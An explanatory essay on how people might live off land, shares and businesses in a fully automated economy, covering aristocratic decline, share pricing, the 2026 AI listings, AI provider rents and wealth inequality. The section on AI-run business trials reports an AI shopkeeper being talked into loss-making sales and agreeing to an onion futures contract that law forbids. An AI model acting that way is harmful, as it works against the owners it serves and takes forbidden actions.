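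Landed aristocrats, a small class that lived off land while everyone else worked, are a precedent for such an economy. Beren points out that before the Industrial Revolution they owned nearly all the capital in most societies and also controlled politics. Within a century or two they had become minor players at best, even though factories, canals and railways needed enormous investments and the aristocrats' capital should have put them in a perfect position to own the new economy.

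Part of Beren's explanation is that the most valuable kind of capital changed. Factories were riskier than farmland, but they could earn much more and expand much faster. They also produced far more per acre than farms, so an industrialist needed little land. Landlords competed for tenants, so they couldn't charge an industrialist much more than the going rate. Even if they had acted together, they would have struggled to decide how much more to charge, because they knew very little about what a factory could earn on a particular site, though they knew a great deal about farming. Most of the gains therefore went to the industrialist.

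This was a relative decline. Beren thinks a minor rich person with a country house today probably lives better than a powerful lord did several hundred years ago, thanks to modern medicine and travel. Humans who owned the land in an AI economy might likewise become much richer while their share of the economy shrank.

British records support some of this story. *A reconsideration of the economic decline of the British aristocracy 1858–2018* (Bond and Morton, 2024) uses probate records, which give the value of people's estates at death, for about 3,000 hereditary peers. Bond and Morton report in The Conversation that, in today's money, the average estate fell from over £20 million in the early twentieth century to about £5 million later, but the median peer was still a millionaire throughout.

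Bond and Morton find that peers' wealth began to decline only after the First World War, not during the agricultural depression that began in the 1870s, which historians have often blamed. Farmland had lost almost two thirds of its value by the early 1900s, while peers' wealth held up. From the 1930s to the 1970s the value of farmland rose at least sixfold, but peers' wealth did not rise with it. Bond and Morton infer that peers had already moved much of their money out of land by the middle of the nineteenth century.

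That inference is weaker than it looks. The records don't list what each peer owned, and the figures leave out land held in family settlements, which is how many great families held their main estates. This omission may partly explain the missing connection with land prices. Bond and Morton reply that income from the estates still added to peers' personal wealth, which is plausible, but the effect would take time to show up.

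They also find that peers did about as well as other rich people. In most years the average peer had several times the average wealth of the richest 1 percent. Newly rich people with new titles raise that average, but the wealth attached to individual titles also tracked the wealth of the rich as a whole. The richest 1 percent's share of Britain's wealth fell from about 70 percent at the end of the nineteenth century to less than 20 percent by the early 1980s.

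Taxes seem to have contributed a lot to the decline in British peers' wealth. The government raised the top rate of inheritance tax from 20 to 40 percent in 1920, and the rate later reached 80 percent. Peers who inherited their titles after the 1920 increase left nearly £10 million less on average, in today's money, than those who inherited before it, although part of that gap probably reflects better tax avoidance.

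The British case supports Beren's conclusion better than the explanation for it. Landowners did lose their position, but there is little sign that industrialists became much richer than them from 1858 onwards. The records begin too late to show whether this happened earlier, when industry was first growing.

The comparison also applies only to the long period in which Trammell expects natural resources to earn a small share of income, since the aristocracy declined while new industries needed little land. The later stage, in which machines have filled the available sites and the owners of those sites receive nearly all income, has no historical precedent. A family that wanted to benefit from that stage would have to keep its land until then and would need other income while it waited.

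## Income from corporate shares

A family waiting for its land to become valuable could live on income from shares. Trammell expects full automation to make companies' capital more productive, especially in the industries most exposed to AI. A fund that owned a small part of every company should then pay out more each year. Not everyone who needs an income owns shares, but those who do would have a claim on the companies' machines.

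### What a shareholder is owed

A share is a claim on whatever a company has left after it has paid everyone else, including workers, suppliers, landlords, lenders and the tax office. The company does not promise shareholders a fixed sum. It can pay out what is left as dividends or spend it on new machines that should raise later dividends.

Shareholders get what is left after everyone else is paid, so a modest change in what others receive can change shareholders' income a lot. Suppose one company runs the whole invented economy. It sells goods worth 1,000 a year and pays 50 in rent for land and 600 in wages to AIs, which leaves 350 for its shareholders. If the AIs' wages rise by 10 percent, the shareholders get only 290, which is 17 percent less.

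Competition can also reduce the profits left for shareholders. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, quotes Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, who thinks competition between OpenAI and Anthropic could leave the AI industry "kind of like Uber and Lyft", earning money but less profitable than Google or Apple. Trammell similarly argues that most of the growth railways made possible went to people who bought and sold the goods that trains carried, and much less went to the railways' owners. Shareholders as a whole could therefore do well even if shareholders in AI developers do badly, which is a good reason to diversify.

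Even in a highly competitive industry, companies have to earn an ordinary return on their machines, or nobody would build more of them. A person who wants to live off shares for decades needs that return to last.

### Growth from capital alone

In the past, each extra machine added less than the one before, because there were too few workers to use it. Under full automation, robots would do that work too. The simplest description of such an economy is the *AK model*:

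Y = A · K

Y is output, K is capital, and A is now the amount each unit of capital produces in a year. Doubling capital doubles output, and another robot adds as much output when there are ten billion robots as when there are ten.

Suppose that in a year 100 robots produce goods worth 30 robots, while 20 robots wear out. Replacing them leaves the owners with a profit worth 10 robots, a return of 10 percent. If the owners consume 2 of the 10 and use the other 8 to build more robots, they start the next year with 108. Those robots also earn 10 percent, so the economy can grow 8 percent a year without any workers or inventions.

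Growth in this model depends on how much owners save. If they consumed 5 of the 10, the economy would grow only 5 percent a year. Better technology also permanently raises the growth rate. If improved robots produced 36 instead of 30, the return would rise to 16 percent, and the economy would grow 14 percent a year if owners still consumed 2. Trammell thinks new kinds of goods might slow this acceleration, but doubts that they would prevent it permanently.

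The AK model leaves out land, so it suits only the period when machines can do all the work but have not yet filled the available space. Land may earn little during that period, so a family that owned both shares and land would have some protection against being wrong about the timing.

### Living off a portfolio

A household might own shares worth 1 million that return 10 percent a year after inflation. If it spends 5 percent of their value each year, its portfolio grows 5 percent a year. After 25 years the shares are worth 3.4 million and the household spends 169,000 a year instead of 50,000. But if the economy has grown 8 percent a year, it is now almost seven times as large, and the household's spending has fallen by about half relative to it.

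The table shows what happens at other rates of spending.

| Share of portfolio spent each year | Spending in the first year | Spending after 25 years | Portfolio after 25 years | Household's share of the economy, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20,000 | 137,000 | 6.8 million | 100% |
| 5% | 50,000 | 169,000 | 3.4 million | 49% |
| 8% | 80,000 | 131,000 | 1.6 million | 24% |
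| 10% | 100,000 | 100,000 | 1.0 million | 15% |
| 12% | 120,000 | 72,000 | 0.6 million | 9% |

Only the household that spends 12 percent becomes poorer in absolute terms. Those that spend 5, 8 or 10 percent become poorer relative to other owners because the average owner spends only 2 percent and reinvests the rest. In the paid-AI version, some of those thrifty owners could be AIs.

A household could also keep its share of the economy by living on 2 percent of its wealth a year, but its annual spending would take more than three decades to overtake that of the 5 percent household. Many people would sensibly choose the higher initial income and let their share shrink.

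A shrinking share does matter when people compete for something scarce. Suppose the household spending 5 percent a year rents the plot under its home for a fifth of its budget. If landowners receive a constant fraction of output, the rent rises 8 percent a year while the household's budget rises 5 percent. Rent takes 40 percent of the budget after 25 years and all of it after 57. Owning the plot would avoid this problem, so owning some land is useful even to people who expect to live mainly off shares.

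Overspending would also be much more dangerous than it is today, when a person who wastes an inheritance can usually get a job. Trammell argues that in an automated economy, a family that spent its fortune could essentially never recover, and therefore expects more people to set up trusts that leave wealth to their descendants without letting them spend it quickly.

Real returns also vary from year to year. Suppose shares gain 60 percent or lose 40 percent each year with equal probability. The average return is 10 percent, but a good year followed by a bad one turns 100 into 160 and then 96. An investor who keeps half the money in cash, and restores that split each year, gains 30 percent or loses 20 percent, so 100 becomes 130 and then 104.

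The *Kelly rule* is a formula for the mix of investments that grows fastest in the long run. In this example, that mix is about 42 percent shares. Trammell points out that if everyone saved at the same rate and had the same investment options, people who roughly followed the rule would almost certainly end up owning nearly everything. A household that has to buy food every year may prefer a more cautious mix, but its share of the economy would then shrink faster.

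### Why share prices could fall while dividends rise

In the AK example, companies earn 10 percent of their value each year, pay out 2 percent as dividends and reinvest the other 8 percent, which makes their shares more valuable. A household that spends 5 percent of the value of its shares each year gets only 2 percent from dividends. It has to raise the rest by selling nearly 3 percent of its shares, so it needs a good price for them.

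The price of a share depends on all the dividends that investors expect from it. If they want a return of r, they will pay D/(1 + r) today for a dividend of D next year. If dividends grow at a rate of g, they will pay D(1 + g)/(1 + r)² for the one after that, and so on. As long as r is greater than g, the whole series adds up to

P = D / (r − g)

A share with a dividend of 5, a required return of 6 percent and dividend growth of 2 percent is worth 5/(0.06 − 0.02), or 125. If automation raises the dividend by 60 percent to 8 and its growth rate to 8 percent, but investors now require a return of 16 percent, the price falls by 20 percent to 8/(0.16 − 0.08), or 100.

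Investors might want higher returns because they expect to be richer. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that people have less reason to save if they expect much higher incomes or expect AI to cause human extinction, so borrowers have to offer more interest to attract their money. Shares compete with bonds for savings, so higher interest rates tend to raise the return that investors want from shares.

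Trammell accepts that share prices may fall but thinks dividends are the relevant comparison. That is right for someone who lives entirely on dividends, but not for someone who has to sell shares to pay for an operation or buy a plot of land. A worker who is still saving would benefit from the lower price, because paying 100 for a dividend of 8 is better than paying 125 for a dividend of 5.

Prices might not fall. In the example, dividend growth rises by 6 percentage points and the required return by 10. The next table keeps the same dividend and growth but varies how strongly the required return responds.

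| Rise in required return for each extra point of growth | New required return | New share price (was 125) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 9% | 800 |
| 1 point | 12% | 200 |
| 1.67 points | 16% | 100 |
| 2 points | 18% | 80 |

The price falls only if the required return rises by more than about 1.4 points for each extra point of growth. The 800 in the first row shouldn't be taken literally, since it depends on dividends growing 8 percent a year forever, but the direction of the change is clear.

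The size of this response depends on how willing people are to have much more to spend in some years than in others, which economists call the *elasticity of intertemporal substitution*. In the standard model, interest rates rise by 1 divided by this elasticity for each extra point of growth. If it is below 1, faster growth therefore lowers share prices relative to dividends. (Chow and colleagues write that this happens when the elasticity is above 1, but their own example requires it to be below 1.)

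Economists disagree about the number. Chow and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.1, which would make share prices collapse. But they also compare interest rates with growth forecasts in many countries and find that rates rise by only about half a point for each point of expected growth, which would make share prices soar. They don't put much trust in any single estimate. Roytburg reports that Halperin's rule of thumb is a one-point rise in rates for each point of growth. Share prices could therefore fall, but these estimates don't make that the most likely outcome.

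Bond markets haven't behaved as the simple theory predicts either. In *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (Mercatus Center, 2026), an interview recorded in March, Halperin put the 30-year interest rate after inflation at 2.75 percent. That was the highest in 20 to 25 years but not unusual by historical standards, and he concluded that investors did not expect explosive growth soon.

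In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) looked at American government bonds around the time of 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. On average, long-term interest rates fell around the releases, by more than a tenth of a percentage point for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases that led forecasters to expect general AI sooner. Investors may have concluded that people would have less to spend in future, or that a disaster had become less likely, but Andrews and Farboodi can't tell which.

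Lower interest rates wouldn't necessarily mean higher share prices. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a paper by Caleb Maresca of New York University in which AI raises economic growth from 2 to 11 percent while the interest rate on safe loans falls to almost zero. But the *equity premium*, the extra return that investors want for holding risky shares, rises from 6 percent to over 20 percent. Investors would therefore require a total return of over 20 percent on shares, since that return is the safe rate plus the premium.

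Share prices could also fall because investors had been too optimistic. Caballero, an economist at MIT, describes a boom in which investors overestimate future returns, share prices rise and companies build a great deal of new capital. When investors learn that returns will be lower than they expected, prices fall but the new capital remains. Someone who bought shares near the peak could lose a lot of money even though the technology worked.

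### Missing tomorrow's companies

Owning shares in today's companies may not be enough. Shares in every British canal in 1820 gave their owner no stake in the railways that later took the canals' traffic. Full automation might likewise create new kinds of capital, and the most valuable companies of 2060 might own things that nobody makes yet.

One common solution is an *index fund*, which buys shares in all the companies on a list in proportion to their value. Its owner doesn't have to guess which companies will succeed, because the successful ones become a larger part of the fund. But these funds generally hold only companies listed on a stock market, where anyone can buy shares. Founders of private companies can choose their investors, and there are too many start-ups for an ordinary saver to buy a small piece of each.

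Trammell notes that a significant part of each year's growth comes from small new companies that expand very quickly, largely by taking customers from older ones. These companies are typically private at that stage, so most of the gains go to founders, early employees and private investors.

Suppose capital as a whole returns 10 percent a year and the economy grows 8 percent, but an index fund returns only 7 percent because it misses the early growth of new companies. If a household invested in the fund spends 2 percent of its portfolio each year, the portfolio grows 5 percent a year. The household's share of the economy would halve in about 25 years, as it would if the household held a share of all capital and spent 5 percent. The fund could buy the new companies once they listed, but at prices that already reflected their early growth.

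*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen 2026), a paper written mostly by AI agents to a human economist's specification, models a more sudden version of this problem. In the model, a leap in AI raises total consumption by 50 percent but halves the typical household's share of it, so the household consumes 25 percent less. Dividends from listed AI companies more than triple, while those from other listed companies rise by a fifth. AI shares therefore offer households only partial insurance, because founders and early investors hold much of the AI capital and some of the companies don't exist yet.

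This insurance is also expensive. If there is a 1 percent chance of such a leap each year, AI shares in the model cost roughly twice as much relative to their dividends as other shares do. The model assumes the size of the household's loss, so it can't show how much protection a real household needs. But it shows why people might reasonably buy AI shares at prices that look too high.

Rich investors have better access to private companies and can spread fixed costs, such as investigating a start-up, over more money. Trammell cites Piketty's finding that the largest American university endowments earned the highest returns between 1980 and 2010. The gap in returns between large and small investors could persist after full automation, even if everyone used AI advisers, because some investments would still be open only to large private investors.

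Private companies' share of corporate capital has also grown. Trammell calculates that in the United States, excluding financial companies, it rose from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent now. The usual explanation is that companies depend more on software, research and other assets that outsiders find hard to value. Publishing enough detail to convince small investors might also help a company's competitors. Trammell expects such assets to become still more important, but adds that AI could make them easier to value or make small savings easier to pool.

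The rise in the private share of capital from 8 to 19 percent does not show that private capital earns more, and listed companies still own the other 81 percent. An index fund misses the gains from successful start-ups, but it also avoids the losses from the many that fail. Its owner also has some indirect access to private companies, because listed companies such as Microsoft own parts of private ones such as OpenAI.

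### The AI listings of 2026

Until 2026, the leading AI start-ups were growing, but the public couldn't buy their shares. By June, three huge AI listings were under way, according to Dina (2026) in *OpenAI files confidentially for IPO as AI rivals race to list*. Anthropic had just filed to list at a valuation of $965 billion, OpenAI had filed confidentially, and SpaceX was days away from listing.

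Two of the three IPOs have now happened. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that SpaceX raised $75 billion in June and that Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion when it listed on 19 November. OpenAI is still private. Its president, Greg Brockman, said at a conference in early November that it expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027, according to Kitson's *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (2026).

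These listings are evidence against the idea that the most important companies will stay private indefinitely. Trammell argues that companies accept the burdens of going public mainly to reach a larger pool of money, and that they would stop going public if a few people owned almost everything. That may eventually happen, but in 2026 two very large companies still chose to raise money from the public.

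The public invested late, however. Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026) gives a value more than 50 percent above June's, and Anthropic was private throughout that period. An investor who bought at $1.5 trillion would need the company to be worth about $15 trillion to make ten times their money.

The $81.3 billion that Anthropic raised was also only a little over 5 percent of the company's value. Revell (2026), in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, reports that up to a fifth of the offered shares were for small investors, which comes to at most about 1 percent of the company.

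Everyone else could buy once trading began, but at a higher price. According to CBS News, the shares opened at $111.50, above the $83 offer price. They closed at just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Buyers at the offer price were then up 17 percent, while buyers at the opening price were down about 13 percent.

A person could live off shares without having owned Anthropic from the beginning. If the price at listing was fair, a buyer can still expect the ordinary return from then on, and in an AK economy that could support a comfortable life. But late buyers lose part of their share of the economy, and they would lose more each time a new group of companies did most of its growing while privately held.

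## Selling and buying what AIs make

A household could start its own business instead of buying into a company like Anthropic after much of its growth has already happened. Under full automation, its owners would need no skill, because AIs could choose the products, run the machines and deal with customers. But anyone else with some money could do the same, which limits what the owners can earn.

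### What is left for the owner of a bakery

Suppose a family invests 400,000 in ovens and robots and opens a bakery run entirely by AIs. The table shows the bakery's income and spending in a year when it is the only one in town and in a year after rivals have opened. For simplicity, the bakery sells the same number of loaves in both years.

| | Before rivals | After rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Sales of bread | 500,000 | 420,000 |
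| Ingredients | 150,000 | 150,000 |
| Rent for the site | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Replacing worn-out equipment | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Electricity | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Computing power | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Fee for the AI model | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| **Left for the family** | **120,000** | **40,000** |
| Return on 400,000 | 30% | 10% |

If other investments return 10 percent, a bakery that returns 30 percent attracts imitators. They undercut the family, and the price of bread falls, in this case by 16 percent, until opening another bakery would earn no more than 10 percent. Economists call this *free entry* and say it leads to "zero profit", because they count the ordinary return on the owner's money as a cost. Song assumes free entry too, so automated goods in that model sell for exactly what they cost to make.

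Human bakers have some protection from imitators because their skill takes years to learn. A family that runs its bakery with a rented AI has no such protection, since a rival can rent the same AI the same day. If the family finds a faster oven, it earns more until the other bakeries buy one, and after that the customers benefit.

The remaining 40,000 is a payment for the family's money, not for work. Someone with no savings could borrow the 400,000, but if lenders also want 10 percent, the interest would take the whole 40,000. People without property could therefore no longer acquire it by starting a business.

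To earn more than the ordinary return for long, the family needs something that rivals can't copy. A site next to a busy station would do, but only if the family owns it, because a landlord can raise the rent when the lease ends. A licence that the town gives to only one bakery would also work, as would a brand that customers prefer. The AI model may be the most valuable of these, because every bakery needs one. Its owner can charge a bakery up to what the bakery would lose by switching to the next best model.

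Computing power earns a lasting rent only in some conditions. In one of Song's simulations, nobody can make more chips, but better technology lets the existing ones do more, and people want only a fixed quantity of automated goods. The total rent on the chips falls from 64 to almost nothing (the units have no meaning outside the model). In another, computing power puts a hard limit on how much the economy can make, people keep wanting more than that, and the rent rises from 446 to 607. So chip owners can't rely on scarcity and have to keep holding back production.

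### How much the AI provider could take

If the provider of the AI model can charge every business in the economy, its rent could be very large. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) explores this with a simulation of 2,000 households and a single firm that stands for all production. Employees and robots do the routine half of the firm's work, and employees and AI do the cognitive half. During the simulation, machines' share of tasks rises from half to about 95 percent in routine work and 99 percent in cognitive work. The program records every payment as somebody else's income, so money can't appear or vanish.

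Owners of robots and chips earn only a competitive return in this economy, because anyone can buy similar ones. A trained model and its brand are harder to copy, so the provider charges more than the service costs to supply. Once automation is nearly complete, this rent amounts to about 13 percent of output.

That number comes largely from Wossnig's assumption that the provider keeps a quarter of the value of cognitive work, since a quarter of half the economy is an eighth. The quarter has some support in research on American firms, whose prices rose from about 21 percent above marginal cost in 1980 to 61 percent in 2016, mainly because of firms with a lot of intellectual property. But economists dispute those figures, and Wossnig calls the quarter illustrative.

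The rent grows if the provider can charge more as businesses come to depend on it, or if companies built around AI displace those that employ people. It also grows if the software inside robots earns a rent of its own. The last column of the table applies to a country whose AI provider is foreign and pays no tax there.

| Assumption about the rent | Rent as a share of output | Share of the country's capital that foreigners end up owning |
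|---|---|---|
| Fixed share of cognitive work | 13% | 69% |
| Provider's pricing power rises with automation | about 25% | 82% |
| AI takes over a growing share of production | about 20% | 95–99% |
| Both of these | nearly 50% | 95–99% |
| Robot software earns the same rent as AI | about 25% | almost all |

The provider spends its rent on shares in the country's companies, so foreign ownership rises each year and more of the companies' profits go abroad too. An ordinary tax on company profits does little to stop this, because firms deduct the provider's fee from their taxable profits. A 10 percent levy on the value that AI produces in the country collects 3.7 percent of output and holds foreign ownership to about half.

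If the provider is domestic, its income stays in the country but goes to shareholders. The richest tenth of households then hold about 47 percent of wealth, compared with 44 percent when the provider is foreign. Inequality is lower with a foreign provider only because the richest beneficiaries live abroad.

The foreign takeover also depends on what the provider does with its money. In the main version, the provider can only use it to buy the country's assets. If it instead takes all its income home as goods, it ends up owning none of the country's capital, but output is 25 to 30 percent lower because people invest less in the country. Wossnig thinks the realistic case is between these two, and suggests that providers might take home about half their income.

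A simulation like this can trace the effects of a rent through many rounds of saving and investment, which are hard to work out by hand, and can compare policies. The levy on AI reached the rent and a tax on robots mostly missed it, whether the provider kept 10 percent or 40 percent of the value of cognitive work. But the simulation can't predict the size of the rent, because that is one of its assumptions. Wossnig notes that the leading AI companies were still losing money in mid-2026 and that a lasting rent requires the market to stay concentrated. If several providers offered equally good models, free entry could compete away their profits, as it does the bakery's.

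The simulation also does not reach full automation. Workers still receive about 40 percent of income even when automation creates no new kinds of work for them, because the remaining human tasks become more valuable. Without those wages, a country that had sold its companies to a foreign AI provider would have little left except its land.

### Trials of AI-run businesses

In practice, AIs running businesses have so far struggled to make a profit. Most of the public trials involve Andon Labs, a start-up that puts AIs in charge of real businesses. In 2025, Andon Labs and Anthropic had a version of the AI model Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the shop lost money at first, partly because employees talked the AI into selling them tungsten cubes at a substantial loss.

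For the second phase, Anthropic and Andon Labs switched to newer models and gave the AI better tools, including a record of what it had paid for its stock. They also made it check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Loss-making weeks became rare, but people still had to stock the shelves, approve purchases and step in when the AI made mistakes, such as agreeing to a contract on the future price of onions, which a 1958 American law forbids.

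Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune (2026) in June 2026 that humans probably couldn't do much better. He has an interest in that conclusion, and even if he is right, an office shop is an easy case. No rival can put a fridge in the same lunchroom, so some of the shop's profit may be rent on a good site.

At Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, an AI called Mona hires the staff and orders supplies, while human baristas make the coffee (Landymore, 2026, *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*). The café competes with many others in the city. Mona arranged the electricity, internet and permits for outdoor seating, but also bought 3,000 rubber gloves and tinned tomatoes that no dish on the menu needed. In roughly its first month, the café sold $5,700 worth of food and drink and used up more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget. Daily Sabah reports that much of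 this went on one-time set-up costs, so the early loss is weak evidence of whether the café can make a profit.

Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit*, reports in November that the café makes fewer than ten sales on most days. On many days, running the AI costs at least as much as the café takes in. An AI-run shop in San Francisco is also losing money, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

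In the newest trial, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* (December 2026), three leading models each started five online businesses and chose what kind of business to run. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that each business had $1,000, a bank account and the ability to take payments and buy advertising, but all 15 lost money.

| AI model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
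|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

Together the AIs lost $2,742, not counting computing costs. Astra came first because it spent very little, though it sold nothing. Claude sold building-permit reports and same-day funeral programmes, but spent more on advertising than it earned. About 1.7 percent of the people who clicked on its advertisements bought something, compared with a typical 4 percent for human-run businesses.

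Many successful human businesses lost money in their first three days. Still, much as with the café, these AIs can set up a business but have trouble finding something that enough people want to buy. They do better in simulations, where a program supplies the customers. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the best model finishes a simulated year of running vending machines with about $15,500 on average.

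Better models may well fix this, but that wouldn't necessarily make their owners rich. If one AI can spot a gap in the market for funeral programmes, so can every other copy of it. Faisal mentions a rule that each business had to offer something customers couldn't get by asking a chatbot. Human owners would face a similar constraint outside a trial, because customers with capable AIs of their own could do without many sellers.

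### What a fixed income can buy

The competition that keeps down the family's income from its bakery also makes nearly everything the family buys cheaper. Imagine a person who receives 30,000 a year from shares and spends 18,000 on machine-made goods and 12,000 on rent. If the goods fall to a tenth of their old price, they cost 1,800. With the same rent, the person now spends 13,800 a year, less than half their income. Their *purchasing power*, the amount their money can buy, has risen a great deal although their income hasn't changed.

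Another price cut of 90 percent would save only 1,620 a year, because the person already spends so little on these goods. Even if they became free, the rent would still be 12,000, so 30,000 would buy the old way of life at most two and a half times over. The rent may also rise, since other people have more money left to bid for homes too. A rise to 28,200 would wipe out the whole gain from the first price cut.

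Song derives a formula for how much land each household gets to use once people have bought the automated goods they want:

s = (1 − δ) · μ + δ · ε

Here s is the share of the land that the household uses, and ε is the share it owns. μ is its share of the money people have left after buying automated goods, before any income from land. δ is the fraction of their remaining money, land income included, that people spend on land. If δ is a quarter, a household with 1 percent of the leftover money and no land uses 0.75 percent of the land. If it also owns 1 percent of the land, it uses 1 percent.

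If cheaper goods double what every household has left, each household's μ stays the same, so nobody gets more land. Cheaper goods help a household get more land only if they raise its share of the leftover money, as they can for poor households. For example, if one household has 10 and another has 100, and each spends 5 on machine-made goods, the poorer one has 5 percent of what is left. If those goods become free, its share rises to about 9 percent. It can then get more land, but the richer household can still outbid it for any particular house.

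Prices also won't fall all the way if a seller has no competitors. In the bakery example, doubling the fee for the AI model would cost each bakery another 60,000. If every bakery had to pay it, the price of bread would have to rise about 14 percent to keep the owners' return at 10 percent. Customers would therefore pay the provider's rent whenever they bought bread. People who owned enough shares in the provider would get the money back as dividends.

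### Whether production needs human customers

Companies as a whole can still sell what they make if the public becomes poor, though people sometimes argue that they can't. The money from every sale goes to someone, and that person can spend it. If ten people own everything in an economy that produces 1,000 a year, those ten people have an income of 1,000. They won't buy as much bread as a hundred people would, so bakeries close, and the land and machines go to making yachts or data centres instead. Total spending could fall for a while during such a change, but it doesn't have to stay low.

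In the Slate Star Codex essay *Ascended Economy?* (2016), Scott Alexander describes companies that no longer involve humans at all. In his example, a battery company replaces its inventor with an algorithm that designs better batteries, its workers with robots and its chief executive with a superintelligent program. Each step makes the company more profitable. An automated fund could then replace the human investors' managers, with the advantage that it wouldn't need to pay itself a fortune. The process would end in "robot companies with robot workers owned by robot capitalists".

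Such companies could trade entirely among themselves. A mine could sell metal to a robot factory and spend the money on robots to dig up more metal. This is possible in the AK model, where factories don't need human shoppers to keep going. The example economy in that model would grow 10 percent a year instead of 8 if its owners consumed nothing, because the output they consume could become more factories instead.

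One objection is that an economy like this would be a bubble. Companies today buy machines because they expect consumers to want the products eventually, and if those consumers never appear, investors lose their money. The argument is good if the investors are people, or funds that owe money to people, because people want to spend their money one day. It is much weaker if the investors are AIs that want more computing power, or funds instructed only to grow.

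Whether humans remain customers therefore depends mostly on whether they remain owners. Alexander's automated fund starts with money that people send it, hoping to get more back. As long as the fund pays what it owes them, the depositors can spend the money on anything they like, and some companies will want to sell to them. If their claims lapsed, production could continue without the depositors, so people's spending would give them only limited bargaining power.

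## People who own little, and proposals to give them a share

Most people own too little to live on the income it produces. Bloomberg Government's *Rich Americans Had a Good 2025, While Everyone Else Fell Behind* (2026) reports that the richest 1 percent of American households held 31.7 percent of the country's wealth in the third quarter of 2025, the highest share since the Second World War. That was about $55 trillion, nearly as much as the bottom 90 percent held. The total was little changed at $55.0 trillion in the first quarter of 2026, according to FRED's *Net Worth Held by the Top 1%* (2026).

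### Who owns what

Shares are more concentrated than wealth in general. The top 1 percent held $28.3 trillion in shares in the third quarter of 2025, about half of everything they owned (FRED, *Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares Held by the Top 1%*, 2026). The next 9 percent held $20.9 trillion (FRED, *Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares Held by the 90th to 99th*, 2026).

Trammell gives a full breakdown for 2023. The table applies it to the invented economy, where a hundred people receive a total of 1,000 a year, or 10 each on average.

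| Group | Share of publicly traded stock | Income per person if all income followed this pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 54% | 540 |
| Next 9% | 39% | 43 |
| Next 40% | 6% | 1.5 |
| Poorest 50% | 1% | 0.2 |

The economy would have to grow fiftyfold before someone in the poorest half received what the average person gets at the start.

Economists often summarise such a pattern with the *Gini coefficient*, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. It equals the average gap between the incomes of two people picked at random, divided by twice the average income. If ten of the hundred people own everything in equal shares, the average gap is 18 and the average income is 10, so the Gini coefficient is 0.9.

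Trammell puts the American Gini coefficient at 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and 42 percent held no shares in 2022. If every kind of wealth became equally productive and wages disappeared, the coefficient for income would rise to about 0.75. Trammell expects it to go higher, perhaps to 0.95, because poorer people's wealth is mostly in houses. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

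Income and wealth can move in different directions. The Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025* (2026) found that median family income rose 7 percent after inflation while the average fell 6 percent, so income inequality decreased slightly. This helps families today, but most of them still live on wages, so it is little evidence of how they would manage without wages.

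Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026) reports that shares made up a record 33 percent of household wealth at the end of 2025, compared with about 27 percent at the peak of the internet boom. But the typical direct holding is small. The financial journalist David Beren reports in *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly, 19.0% in 2025* (2026) that 19 percent of families owned shares directly in 2025, and that a typical holding among them was $30,000, which would earn $1,500 a year at a 5 percent return. Many other families own shares only through funds or pensions.

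An equal split would provide much more income. Bloomberg Government's figures imply total American wealth of about $173 trillion, or roughly $500,000 for each of 340 million people. At a 5 percent return, each person would receive $25,000 a year, and a family of four $100,000. The world's private wealth is about $500 trillion, or about $60,000 per person, which would earn $3,000 a year at the same rate. That would transform the lives of the world's poorest people, but nobody could live on it in a rich country at today's prices.

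These sums could change under full automation, which might raise both the amount of capital and the return on it, but also make much of today's housing wealth worth less.

### Why the gaps could widen

After wages disappeared, inequality as measured by the Gini coefficient would stay constant if everyone paid the same tax rate, saved the same fraction of their income, earned the same return and avoided losses, because all fortunes would then grow at the same rate. Trammell doubts this would happen, because richer people have historically saved more and earned more on their investments.

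Small differences in returns and saving add up over decades. Suppose one family is a hundred times as rich as another. The rich family earns 12 percent a year on its wealth and saves four fifths of that, so its fortune grows 9.6 percent a year. The other family earns 8 percent and saves half, so its fortune grows 4 percent a year. After 50 years the less wealthy family has seven times as much as it started with, but the rich family is now nearly 1,400 times as rich as the other.

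In the past, rising wages and new companies limited this process, since new companies made fortunes for founders who had not inherited one. Trammell expects these new fortunes to stop appearing once the entrepreneurs are AIs, because the AIs' existing owners would collect what founders collect now. This prediction assumes that the AIs are owned. If AIs earned and kept their own money, some of the new fortunes could belong to them.

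Young people now invest part of their wages to live on when they are old. Without wages, they would have nothing to invest until someone gave them money or assets. A child's wealth would then depend on how much the parents had per child and how much of it they passed on. Education, talent and upbringing would affect it far less than they do now.

The timing of inheritance would therefore matter a lot. If 1 million grows 5 percent a year, it is worth 7 million after 40 years, so a person who inherits at 60 instead of 20 may receive more but spends most of their life without it. Trammell suggests that parents may respond by giving their children money much earlier.

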